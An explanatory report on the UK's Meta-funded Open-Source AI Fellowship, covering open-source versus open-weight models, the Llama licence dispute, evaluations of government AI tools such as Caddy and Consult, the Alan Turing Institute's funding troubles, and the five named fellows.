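# The UK's Meta-funded Open-Source AI Fellowship for public services

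## The organisations involved and what open-source AI means

On 27 January 2026 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced that a small group of AI specialists would spend the next year inside government as fellows of the Open-Source AI Fellowship, building open-source tools for transport, public safety and defence. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for the fellowship with a $1 million grant. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, runs it.

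DSIT described two kinds of work in the UK government's announcement, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. Fellows would develop models that analyse images and video, so that councils can decide which repairs to make first. They would also build AI that runs offline or inside secured networks, for defence and national security teams that handle sensitive data.

### Who employs, hosts and pays the fellows

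DSIT is the host. When it launched the scheme in July 2025, with the UK government's *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, it said that fellows would join its Incubator for AI (i.AI), the in-house team of engineers behind Humphrey, a bundle of AI tools for civil servants. i.AI is young and fairly small. Trendall (2024), in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*, reported that it started in November 2023 with 30 employees and had passed 40 by September 2024. By mid-2026 the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence put its own size at about 60, most of them recruits from outside the civil service. Five extra engineers would be a noticeable addition to a team like that. Whether all five went there is less certain than the July wording suggests, since the January announcement did not mention i.AI and the call for applications offered a place in "a team" at DSIT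 without naming it. (DSIT itself did not last the year: the prime minister shared out its functions among other departments in July 2026, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.)

The Alan Turing Institute receives Meta's grant and recruited the fellows. Most of its own funding comes from government. According to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026), some critics had called for the government to wind it up, though a midterm review in November 2026 found "positive progress" on value for taxpayers.

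Meta funds the fellowship and makes Llama, the family of AI language models that DSIT named in July 2025 as an example of what the fellows would use. The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* lists Meta as a partner in delivering the pilot, alongside DSIT and the institute, so on paper its role goes beyond funding. Meta has been open about what it wants in return. In *Meta Backs $1 Million Initiative to Get UK's Best AI Talent*, Kaplan (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, hoped the fellows would help show governments how valuable open-source AI can be. A week earlier, Meta had launched a report with the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, on the benefits of treating open-source AI as a genuine option in government projects.

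Fellows join on secondment, a temporary posting in which they keep their existing jobs. A university lecturer who wins a place, for example, works in a DSIT team for 12 months while the university continues to employ her and pay her salary. Her university contract must run beyond the end of the fellowship. Meta funds the scheme through the Alan Turing Institute, which reimburses the university for her salary, up to a cap. Four of the five people DSIT named in January came from universities. The fifth already worked for the institute, which also runs the scheme.

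The Open-Source AI Fellowship can be confused with two other schemes that have similar names. The Turing AI Fellowships are a separate, publicly funded programme for university research. They began as a £46 million initiative, according to the UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, and gained 20 more fellows in November 2026, according to the research funder UKRI. The DSIT Fellowship, which DSIT (2025) advertised two months before the Meta scheme, is a part-time secondment of two or three days a week.

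### Three ways to summarise a confidential document

An "open-source AI tool" has at least two layers: the program that officials use and the trained model inside it. One layer can be open while the other is not, and the practical consequences depend on which one is open.

The department could use ordinary open-source software with no language model. A programmer writes every step of a simple summariser, which counts the words that recur in the report, scores each sentence by how many of those words it contains, and prints the highest scorers. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), from the non-profit Open Source Initiative, sets out the ten conditions usually used to test whether such a program is open source. The source code must be available in the form a programmer would choose to work on, so deliberately scrambled code does not count. The licence must let people alter the program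 and pass on the altered version, and it must not exclude any person, group or field of activity. The summary will probably be crude, but the report never leaves the department's computer, and if a silly sentence appears, an engineer can find and rewrite the rule that picked it.

The department could instead download an open-weight model. Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model produces useful text, and an open-weight developer publishes those numbers as a file. The department loads the file onto its own server, feeds in the report and gets back a fluent summary, so the report again stays on the department's own systems. The department can train the model further on its own past summaries, and it can keep using the same version for years whatever the developer does next. But the file contains no written rules, so if the model misreads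 a table, engineers have no line of code to correct. And unless the developer has also released the training code and described the training data, outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it.

With a closed model, the department never holds the weights. Its software sends the report's text to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, where the model runs, and receives the summary back. The department doesn't need powerful computers of its own, but it depends on a contract to protect the text and on a supplier that can change the price or retire the model. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, works mainly in this way. DSIT announced a partnership with Anthropic for an assistant that will advise job seekers on the same day it announced the fellows, so the government was pursuing both open and closed approaches.

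Kaplan argued for the fellowship by contrasting running a model oneself with renting access to one. He wrote that with a self-run model, sensitive data can stay within government, officials can adapt the model freely, and no closed supplier's contract ties them in. Open weights are enough to make these advantages possible for a confidential report, but the report's protection depends on where the computer is and how secure it is. A department that ran an open-weight model on a rented server abroad would still be sending its report out of the building. Publishing a tool's code doesn't guarantee that the model inside is open either, because an openly licensed program can pass every document to a closed model. Under DSIT's July 2025 plan, the fellows would focus on open-source models and the government would release what they built for wider public use. Whether the plan ensures that the models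 are open depends on what counts as an open-source model.

### Why critics reject the label for Llama

DSIT and Meta both call Llama "open source". The Open Source Initiative disagrees for two reasons, one of which is much harder to answer than the other.

The stronger objection concerns the licence. Llama's weights are free to download, but Meta writes the terms. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* endorses the Free Software Foundation's finding that the Llama 3.1 licence denies users the most basic freedom, to use the model for any purpose. It also finds that the licence breaches two of the ten conditions ordinary software must meet to count as open source, the bans on discriminating against users and on restricting fields of activity. Its plainest example is that newer Llama licences exclude people in the European Union. A comment under the same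 title on the organisation's forum quotes the corresponding clause for Llama 4, which covers the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text).

A British department can ignore that clause because it is outside the European Union, but the clause may still bind the people meant to benefit from the fellows' published work. If a fellow built an image tool around one of the restricted models, a council in Ireland could copy the fellow's code but would have no right to run the model it depends on.

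The other part of the objection concerns what a developer must publish besides the weights. For a program the answer is the source code. For a trained model it was unclear, and in October 2024 the Open Source Initiative released an Open Source AI Definition to settle it. Under version 1.0, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and to make that possible the developer must provide:

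- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The same requirements apply when only a model's weights are called "open source", so a file of weights alone does not qualify, however permissive its licence. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that when volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed. It adds that these results are not certifications.

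This second standard is disputed. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) welcomed the definition's clear stance on what is not open source, but noted that the rules on sharing data remained contentious. Some people want developers to release all the training data, because without it nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model. The Open Source Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. For example, a hospital cannot lawfully publish patient records, but under the present definition it could describe them in enough detail for another hospital to assemble a matching set. The organisation has since begun a research programme that will consider revisions to the definition. The programme is also called the *Open Source AI Fellowship*, but it has no connection with the British scheme.

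"Open-weight" is the accurate term for Llama, whether one finds the AI definition's rules on data too strict or too lax. Llama's licence limits who may use the model, and the Open Source Initiative says its older rules for software are enough to reject it. The department with the confidential report would rarely notice the difference in daily use, because the model runs locally and the text stays private. The difference matters when a lawyer asks whether the licence permits a new use, or when an auditor asks what data the model was trained on.

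### The policy behind the scheme

The fellowship grew out of a wider programme. In January 2025 the government published DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. The OECD records that the government committed to acting on all 50 of the plan's recommendations. Several support something like the fellowship. Clifford wanted government to support open-source solutions where appropriate, publish the code of its AI tools where possible, and bring in AI specialists from outside. He also proposed setting pay for internal AI jobs at 75% or more of the private-sector rate. Secondment avoids the pay problem for a year at a time, because specialists keep their outside salaries and someone other than the government covers them.

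Clifford's plan also supplied the slogan that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He meant that Britain should have "national champions", British companies at the frontier of AI, so that the country would share in the profits and have some say in how the technology develops. Kaplan used the slogan for the fellowship to mean that open-source AI would let the government make its own tools without depending on closed systems from overseas companies. A civil servant who builds a translation tool on Llama is a maker in Kaplan's sense, but Britain is still a taker in Clifford's sense because the underlying model comes from an American company.

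Kyle said the fellowship would help "develop sovereign capabilities where the UK must lead", and gave national security and critical infrastructure as examples. Sovereign capability is the government's term for being able to build and run a technology without relying on foreign suppliers. Open weights help a good deal with running it, since a copy of Llama on a government server would keep working even if Meta stopped developing Llama. They help much less with building it, because Meta decides whether there will be a better version and on what terms. The government has put far more money into building. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), published in the same month as the fellows' names, counted 38 of the 50 actions as met and set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British AI companies.

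## What the government's own AI tools had achieved

When Kyle launched the fellowship in July 2025, he cited Caddy, an existing AI assistant for advice workers, as evidence that it would work. He said Caddy showed "how open AI tools can boost productivity" and that the fellows would help spread that kind of impact across government. The UK government added that fellows could expand Humphrey, and that open-source models could help achieve "up to £45 billion in productivity gains". The support for these claims is uneven. i.AI tested one part of Humphrey in detail and published the tool's errors. It is much harder to tell what the Caddy trial found, and the £45 billion figure is not a finding about open-source AI.

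### How Caddy answers a question

Citizens Advice is a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales on debt, benefits, housing and similar problems. Trainee advisers with a difficult case used to message a supervisor, but supervisors could not keep up as demand rose. The Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, in Greater Manchester, built a first version of Caddy in about four weeks. A sturdier version took about a year because volunteers could give the project only about two days a week, according to *Building Caddy* (2025), a write-up by SCVO, Scotland's membership body for charities.

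Suppose a client phones to ask whether the council can recover a debt from her benefits. Going by Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, the pilot version worked like this:

1. The adviser types the question into the office's usual chat program.
2. Caddy searches two websites, GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, for relevant passages.
3. A language model drafts an answer from those passages, with links to them.
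4. A supervisor reads the draft, edits it or adds context, and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.
5. The adviser receives the approved answer and explains it to the client.

Engineers call this combination of search and drafting retrieval-augmented generation. A language model that relies only on its training may give an outdated rule or make one up. Supplying the current guidance makes this less likely, and the links let the supervisor check the answer. But if the two websites don't cover the client's problem, the search will find little for the model to use.

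Caddy, the government's main example for the open-source fellowship, has open code that any call centre can copy. But in March 2025, a few months before the fellowship launched, it relied on a closed model, Anthropic's Claude, according to SCVO.

### What the Caddy trial measured

According to the July 2025 announcement, early tests across 1,000 calls showed that Caddy could halve response times, that 80% of its answers were ready to use without revision, and that advisers who had it were "twice as confident" in giving accurate answers.

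*Caddy*, a short project summary by the Incubator for AI, describes the test as a randomised controlled trial, in which advisers are assigned at random to work with or without the tool. This is a good design, but the summary doesn't give the number of advisers in each group or the share of each group who felt confident, so readers cannot work out how large or how certain the effects were.

The announcement also changed the result on confidence. i.AI found that advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence, which doesn't mean that any adviser's confidence doubled. The trial would have produced the same result if 40 in 100 advisers felt confident without Caddy and 80 in 100 with it. Confident advisers can also be wrong. Andreas Varotsis, i.AI's head of AI capability, was more careful in UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. He reported that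 advisers with Caddy were one and a half times more likely to say they could resolve the client's problem, and he called the results exciting but "not perfect".

"Halve" refers to at least two different measurements. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices, where the time to get an answer fell from ten minutes to four, a drop of 60% that the write-up calls 50%. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a repost of a Sky News story, reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. Neither figure measures the time callers spend on hold, although the headline is about waiting times. Shorter calls should shorten the queue, but how much depends on how many people are calling.

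The 80% figure means that one draft in five needed a supervisor to fix or reject it. Citizens Advice traced the failures to vague questions and to gaps in the two websites, especially on specialised welfare and debt cases. By September 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Building better frontline services* described Caddy as routing answers for human checks "when needed". That may only be loose wording, but Citizens Advice had been considering whether experienced advisers could approve low-risk answers themselves. If offices now allow this, the trial, which relied on supervisors' checks, no longer describes the tool they are using.

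The Incubator for AI (i.AI) acknowledged in *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) that some people in its trials' control groups had borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool being tested, which it did not name. This shrinks the measured difference between the groups, so it would make i.AI's tools look less effective than they are.

### Consult, the best-tested part of Humphrey

Humphrey is named after a fictional Whitehall official in the BBC sitcom *Yes Minister*, according to UKAuthority's launch report, *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service*. It includes Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, and Redbox, a chatbot for working with documents. It also covers note-taking, for which i.AI built a tool called Minute.

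Consult first proposes a list of themes that recur across all the responses to a question, and officials edit the list. A language model then tags each response with the themes that apply. i.AI's own staff ran the first live test, on just over 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation about lip fillers and other cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided up the responses, then checked and corrected Consult's tags for each one (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025).

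The officials left Consult's choice of themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The average F1 score, which gives partial credit when only some themes match, was 0.76 out of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of the correct themes that Consult found, and precision, the share of Consult's themes that were correct. If an official chose themes A and C and Consult chose only A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1, and F1 is 2 ÷ (1/0.5 + 1/1), or about 0.67.

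Consult missed themes more often than it added wrong ones. The officials inserted 1,671 tags and deleted 763. Consult was especially poor at identifying responses that fitted nothing on the list, using the tag "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. The editing of the list was partly responsible, because the officials later decided that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of these cases.

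Makinson and colleagues argue that such errors matter little, since policy depends on which themes come top and not on exact counts. The rankings mostly support this, as themes moved by about one place on average. But in their example question, the two most common themes swapped places. Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, while the officials counted A 250 times and B 329 times. The evaluation describes the top three as "unchanged", which is true of the three as a group, but a minister who asked for the public's single biggest concern would have got a different answer from Consult than from the officials.

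The test probably overstates how well Consult would match officials who tagged responses without seeing its tags first. The officials in the test saw Consult's tags before choosing their own and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. People in that position tend to accept a plausible tag.

This problem also affects the result that the government has publicised most. DSIT reported in October 2025, in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. The run cost £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. DSIT concluded that the tool was at least as accurate as people.

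That conclusion doesn't follow if both groups were correcting Consult's suggestions, as the summary in the Incubator for AI's *Insights* implies. Reviewers who change different tags each end up closer to Consult than to each other. The published percentages fit this explanation. Reviewers left Consult's tags alone for 64% to 69% of responses, and at least one reviewer matched Consult exactly for 83%. By these figures, both reviewers kept Consult's tags for about half of all responses, which is nearly all of the 55% the two groups agreed on.

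Consult did not handle all 50,000 responses in the same way either. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, had policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. It also considered about 4,100 responses from two campaigns separately, because those responses did not follow its questionnaire.

The largest test was a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits and employment support, which drew over 85,000 answers to individual questions. The 125 reviewers kept Consult's tags for 73% of responses, and i.AI found no evidence of bias. In a smaller exercise at DSIT, with 800 responses, Consult helped officials find the main themes faster, but they still had to read every response to write the report.

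### Open code, mostly closed models

There is less evidence on Minute. i.AI tried it with 400 users in 22 councils, but its list of evaluations in July 2026 included none for Minute. The Ministry of Justice copied Minute's code to build Justice Transcribe for probation officers. In early results, officers using it spent half as long on notes, and a thousand of them had the tool by October 2025.

i.AI built Parlex to search parliamentary debates and Lex to search British legislation dating back to 1267. Lex provides search without a fixed model. Users connect it to an assistant they already have, such as Microsoft Copilot or Anthropic's Claude Code, according to the Incubator for AI's *Building better government*. Redbox also let users choose a model. DSIT's *Redbox*, the official record of the tool, describes the options as "the world's most advanced LLMs" (large language models).

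i.AI has published the code for Consult, Minute, Redbox and Lex, and the Ministry of Justice's copy shows what open code can do for a second department. The case for open models is another matter. Makinson and colleagues do not name the model inside Consult, and none of the results above compares an open-weight model with a closed one. A fellow who replaced Claude with Llama in Caddy would have to run the trial again to know whether 80% of the drafts were still good enough.

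### What the £45 billion counts

DSIT had used the £45 billion figure two months before the fellowship announcement, in the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, for the productivity savings on offer from better use of technology across public services. That description would include savings that involve no AI, such as those from a council moving a paper form online. The figure is an estimate of what the public sector might save, and neither announcement explains how it was calculated. The government's claim that open-source models could "help unlock" the sum would be true of almost any useful software.

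i.AI estimates that officials spend 75,000 working days a year sorting consultation responses by hand, at a cost of about £20 million. If Consult eliminated all of that work, the yearly saving would be less than 0.05% of £45 billion.

The savings i.AI has reported so far are smaller and not entirely consistent. In July 2026 it put them at thousands of hours and over half a million pounds, from 26 consultations. By September, i.AI's *Building a Better Britain with AI* put the figure at 200,000 hours. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, a progress page current in early December, lists 38 consultations, "tens of thousands" of hours and millions of pounds.

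### From pilot to wide use

In January 2026, in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On*, ministers promised to take proven AI tools in public services and scale them nationwide. i.AI's tools had got this far by the end of the year:

| Tool | Job | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | turns old planning documents into digital map data | open to every council in England; over 120 using it |
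| Caddy | drafts answers for advisers | over 40 of 250 Citizens Advice offices |
| Consult | sorts consultation responses | 38 consultations in 10 departments |
| Minute | writes up meetings | 22 councils and some ministers' offices |
| Parlex | searches parliamentary records | over 700 active users |
| Redbox | chats about documents | over 6,000 users before i.AI closed it |

Most of these tools have moved well beyond demonstrations but are still far from national use. Citizens Advice had planned to take Caddy nationwide in 2025, but in September 2026 about five in six offices still did not have it, and more than 70 were on a waiting list. Consult should reach all central departments from 2027, subject to more testing.

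Extract has come closest, but the estimate of how much time it saves has fallen. In May 2025, early testing suggested that the tool could do one to two hours of manual work in under a minute. A year later, i.AI published an evaluation based on research with over 30 planning authorities and more than 400 records. It found that Extract often produced a good draft but that someone had to check and correct it, and it estimated that the tool saved about half the time overall.

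i.AI had hoped to make Medguard a tool to help pharmacists spot dangerous prescriptions, but the data were too poor, so the team ran a study instead. Across 277 cases that experts reviewed, the system caught every known prescribing problem and raised false alarms for 17% of patients. It both found all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. i.AI published these results along with 45 detailed cases showing where and why the system failed.

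i.AI shut down Redbox even though it had more users than i.AI reports for any of the other tools. Microsoft and other companies had begun to offer similar assistants inside software that departments already paid for, so the team moved its engineers to other work. The trade department kept its own version, DBT Assist, which was already quite different from the original after two years of changes, according to Dennen and Chernbumroong's *From Redbox to DBT Assist*. What the engineers had learned also helped the Government Digital Service build GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the public. The government decided in 2026 to extend it nationwide, according to MLex's *AI chatbot for UK govt services advice to be rollout nationally*.

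## From Meta's grant to the five fellows, July 2025 to January 2026

DSIT announced the fellowship on 11 July 2025. It offered AI experts a 12-month "tour of duty" in government, starting in January 2026 and funded by Meta's $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute. At the time of the announcement, six Citizens Advice call centres were using Caddy, and the first central government team had just started using it.

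Departments would choose the problems, but the UK government gave some examples. An assistant could translate sensitive documents for national security staff without any text leaving government systems. A tool trained on British law and policy could help officials make planning decisions faster and more fairly. AI that works offline could support emergency crews or NHS staff when the power or the network fails. DSIT also suggested fellows could extend Humphrey, or use construction planning data to get new homes approved sooner.

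DSIT was much firmer about publication. In its notes for journalists, it promised that within the 12 months "all use cases will be developed, announced, and open-sourced". For fellows who started in late January 2026, the deadline is late January 2027. DSIT presumably meant that the code would be open-sourced, since a use case is a purpose, such as translating documents, and can't be licensed. A department could publish the code of a planning tool without much difficulty. It could also publish a translation program while keeping the translated documents secret, but it would have to disclose that it uses such a program. DSIT made no exception for security work, even though it listed that work first.

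DSIT's announcement also said that fellows would use "open-source AI models like Meta's Llama 3.5", but Meta had released no model of that name. Its version numbers went from Llama 3.3 in December 2024 to Llama 4 in April 2025. Kaplan, writing for Meta, referred only to "Llama models". Llama was just an example, so the mistake did not bind the fellows, but readers could not tell which version's licence DSIT had in mind. The licences differ, and the exclusion of users in the European Union, for instance, covers Llama 4.

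### Who could apply

The Alan Turing Institute wanted people who could develop specialised AI models and engineer secure systems. In its call for applicants, it asked for "a builder's mindset with experience shipping technical products" and the ability to design and deliver complex AI systems independently. These criteria fit a senior engineer at a technology company at least as well as they fit a university lecturer. Kaplan, too, presented the scheme as a way to bring expertise into government "from the private sector and elsewhere".

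The financial terms suited universities better than companies. Applicants had to work for a UK organisation, which would be reimbursed for up to £85,000 a year of their salary. A university that paid a lecturer £60,000 would get all of it back and could hire someone to cover her teaching. A London AI company that paid an engineer £150,000 would have to cover the remaining £65,000 while the engineer was away. Someone between jobs could not apply because they had no employer to second them.

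Secondment therefore solved the government's pay problem only for specialists who earned less than the cap or not much more. Everyone DSIT later named came from a university or from the institute itself. The terms made that likely, but without figures on who applied, it is impossible to tell whether company engineers did not apply or were turned down.

The call described the scheme as a pilot and gave it aims beyond building tools. The partners hoped to support and keep top researchers in the UK, strengthen the government's skills in open-source technology, and make it easier for people to move between the civil service and outside jobs. A fellow whose tool nobody adopted could still serve some of these aims, for example by joining i.AI afterwards.

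### How far $1 million goes

The grant was worth about £728,000 in January 2026, by the conversion that Booth (2026), in *Ministers accept $1m from Meta to fund defence and security AI*, gave in the Guardian. At the cap of £85,000 for a full year, that is enough for eight fellows:

| Fellows | Cost at the cap | Difference from £728,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £425,000 | £303,000 left over |
| 8 | £680,000 | £48,000 left over |
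| 10 | £850,000 | £122,000 short |

Some early coverage gave the number of fellows as ten. On the day of the launch, OpenVoiceNews' *Government Partners with Meta to Launch AI Fellowship Scheme* (2025) reported that the money would support "up to ten fellowships". It gave no source, and neither DSIT's announcement nor Kaplan's post contains a number. The article also made other errors. It reported that Caddy had halved waiting times in call centres, when DSIT had said only that it could, and it gave Kaplan the wrong job title. Still, the grant could have covered ten people if their salary costs averaged no more than £72,800, and many university lecturers earn less than that. The number may have come from a briefing or from a rough division of the grant. Either way, it is poor evidence that the partners planned for ten fellows but recruited only five.

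Under the published terms, the five people named in January would cost at most £425,000 in salaries. This leaves at least £303,000, over two-fifths of the grant, and the partners do not explain in their announcements what it is for. Some of it could reasonably go on administration, computing or travel. If the cap applies to gross pay alone, some would also go on employers' pension and National Insurance contributions, which typically add a quarter or more to the cost of a university salary. The institute could also have kept money back for a second group of fellows, as one might with a pilot. One of the five already worked for the institute, so if the grant covers his salary on the same terms, the institute is using part of the grant to pay an existing employee.

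The $1 million reported in January 2026 was Meta's July 2025 grant, not a second one. Some of the January coverage gave the impression that Meta had just offered the money, and Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta* called it an investment that the government had now announced. Tabahriti (2026), in *UK announces Meta-backed AI team to upgrade public services*, reported for Reuters that Meta had announced the funding six months earlier.

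### The Alan Turing Institute under pressure

Meta's $1 million grant came at a difficult time for the Alan Turing Institute. The institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) reports income of £49.0 million in the year to March 2025 and a deficit of £9.2 million, which the institute covered from reserves. Donations brought in only £0.2 million. Managers were looking for new public and private funding, so the grant was welcome, but it came to about 1.5% of a year's income.

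The government had far more influence over the institute than Meta did. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, had awarded the institute £100 million over five years for its core costs, including £19 million for 2025-26. In July 2025, the month the fellowship launched, Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, demanding that it put defence, national security and sovereign capabilities first. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that Kyle made further government investment depend on the "delivery of the vision" in his letter. He also suggested new leadership and said the institute's long-term funding could be reviewed in 2026.

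Kyle wrote that the institute's "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. Staff had alleged earlier in the year that he had threatened to withdraw funding. In mid-August the institute agreed to do more on defence, as Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported. It then announced a new mission to protect energy, transport and other critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Its board asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, how the institute could best support the government's plans for AI in defence and intelligence.

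The closure, spinning out or completion of 78 research projects, which Computer Weekly also attributes to Kyle's letter, was decided before he wrote it. The institute's annual report places those decisions in the year that ended on 31 March 2025, more than three months before the letter. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, wrote in the report that the decisions were in line with conditions set by EPSRC and followed an independent review in 2023. According to the BBC, the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said in April 2025 that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. The 78 also include projects that had finished and others that left the institute to continue elsewhere. The institute had already cut most of its portfolio when Kyle intervened, and he changed the direction of the remaining work.

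Even that change was less abrupt than it sounds in the letter. The institute's subsidiary had earned £14.4 million, or 29% of the group's income, from a defence and security partnership in 2024-25. After the cuts, the institute kept its health and environment programmes alongside its defence programme.

The fellowship suited this new direction well, although there is no evidence that Kyle planned the letter and the fellowship together. DSIT listed secure translation for national security first among its suggested problems. The photograph Kaplan published with his post shows him and Kyle with Gurr and Hushpreet Dhaliwal, the institute's deputy director of defence and security.

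The institute also had recent experience with the type of model the fellows would need. In spring 2025 the government had commissioned it to find out how small a language model could be and still reason well about a complicated real task. In six weeks its researchers built a model with 3 billion parameters that runs on a laptop. They trained it to answer health queries from a patient's symptoms and medical history, and found that it performed comparably to the best large models on that one task. They published the full code.

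Innes resigned on 27 August 2025, before the fellows arrived. At the end of 2024, 93 staff had signed a letter expressing a lack of confidence in the institute's leadership. By January 2026 Girolami was acting chief executive. Innes's permanent successor was George Williamson, who came from HMGCC, a government organisation that develops technology for national security. In October 2026 Williamson argued that the UK needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that others could cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). The fellowship partly addresses his concern, because Llama is foreign but Meta cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

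The institute's funders remained unsatisfied for much of 2026. An independent review described in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found clear evidence of excellent science but called for clearer focus, stronger governance and better value for money. By the end of November, Times Higher Education had reported that reviewers thought the institute was on the right trajectory.

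### The five people named in January

The UK government introduced the fellows on 27 January 2026. Kyle had moved to the business and trade department by then, so Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, presented them. DSIT gave each person a line of description:

- Armin Mustafa, of the University of Surrey, is an expert in computer vision, which is AI that extracts information from images and video.
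- Angus Williams is a senior data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute who applies machine learning to practical problems in the public sector.
- Shan Luo, an associate professor at King's College London, works on computer vision and robotics.
- Frank Soboczenski, an assistant professor at the University of York, specialises in trustworthy AI and in systems whose failure could endanger people.
- Mingfei Sun, an assistant professor at the University of Manchester, works on large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it for good results.

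DSIT did not say who would work on what. Mustafa and Luo are the obvious candidates for the image-analysis work on transport, and Soboczenski's background would be useful wherever a wrong answer is dangerous. Sun's background in reinforcement learning is harder to match to a project, because developers use the technique in robotics, language models and many other areas. The institute had asked for expertise in secure systems engineering, which does not appear in any of the five fellows' biographies, though these are only one line each and leave out a great deal. If the group does lack a security engineer, the fellows who build tools for secured networks will depend on government staff for that work.

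According to *King's robotics and AI specialist helps government upgrade public services* (2026), published by Luo's university, King's College London, his research group wants to give robots a human-like sense of touch so that they can handle delicate objects safely. In December 2025 he won an EPSRC fellowship for TacDiff, a project that uses simulations to design such robots and to narrow the gap between how they perform in the laboratory and in real use. King's does not explain how he will divide his time between TacDiff and the government. Luo valued the chance to apply advanced research to the civil service's problems, and he named transparency and reproducibility as benefits of working in the open.

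Booth's report in the Guardian led with critics' warnings about the government's closeness to American technology companies, and counted four experts instead of five. Other early coverage suggests that the missing fellow was Sun. On the day of the announcement, PublicTechnology named only Mustafa, Luo, Soboczenski and Williams. Tabahriti's Reuters report that day named nobody but listed the group's areas of expertise as computer vision, machine learning for the public sector, robotics-driven imaging, and trustworthy, safety-critical systems. These areas match the same four people and do not include reinforcement learning. A day later, Dunton (2026), in *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services*, listed all five, as the government's page does.

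Three newsrooms are unlikely to have all left out Sun by chance. Most likely DSIT first sent journalists a version with four names and added Sun soon afterwards, though the government's page records no such change. Five is the better figure, but there may have been more fellows, since DSIT introduced the list with the word "including".

### How the tasks changed

The work that DSIT described in January differed a good deal from the examples it had given in July.

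| Area | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National security and defence | assistants that translate and process sensitive documents on government systems | AI that runs offline or on secured networks and supports decisions |
| Transport | none | analysis of images and video to help councils rank repairs |
| Planning | tools trained on UK law and policy; faster approval of new homes | none |
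| Emergencies and health | offline help for emergency crews and NHS staff | no specific tool |
| Office work | additions to Humphrey | none |

Only the secure tools appear on both lists, and their emphasis moved from translation to helping defence and security teams make "vital decisions". That is a broader and more sensitive job, because a tool that supports decisions may influence which options a commander considers. DSIT did not describe the decisions, so it is unclear how far the plan changed.

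Health and policing were still mentioned, but in looser terms. Murray said that the fellows would play a pivotal role in "re-wiring our healthcare, police, transport systems and more". Dunton paraphrased this as saying that additional areas of work "will involve healthcare and policing". DSIT announced no tool for either, so the minister's remark is better read as a hope.

DSIT had presented the July list only as possibilities, and it did not explain the differences. The fellows' skills may account for some of them. Two of the five specialise in computer vision, which is well suited to assessing photographs of damaged infrastructure, while DSIT described none of the five as an expert in language or law. Planning also needed less help because i.AI was already building Extract for planning authorities. Or departments may have asked for other things, as the scheme intended them to.

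Computer Weekly noted that the transport project fits poorly with the Turing Institute's turn towards national security and looks closer to Labour's aim of showing that AI can improve public services. The fellowship has had to serve both purposes, because the institute needed to show the government it was serious about defence and ministers needed something voters might see on their own streets.

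The promise about publication also became weaker. In January DSIT said the fellows would spend the next year "developing open-source tools", but it did not repeat the July commitment to announce and release them all before the year was over. It did not withdraw that commitment either, so the July wording remains the fairest standard for judging what the fellows publish.

### Who will own the tools

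According to several accounts, the British government will own whatever the fellows build. In *UK deploys AI experts to upgrade public services and boost national security* (2026), the law firm CMS tells clients, without citing a source, that the government "will retain full ownership of all technologies developed". Tabahriti was more careful and attributed the claim to Meta.

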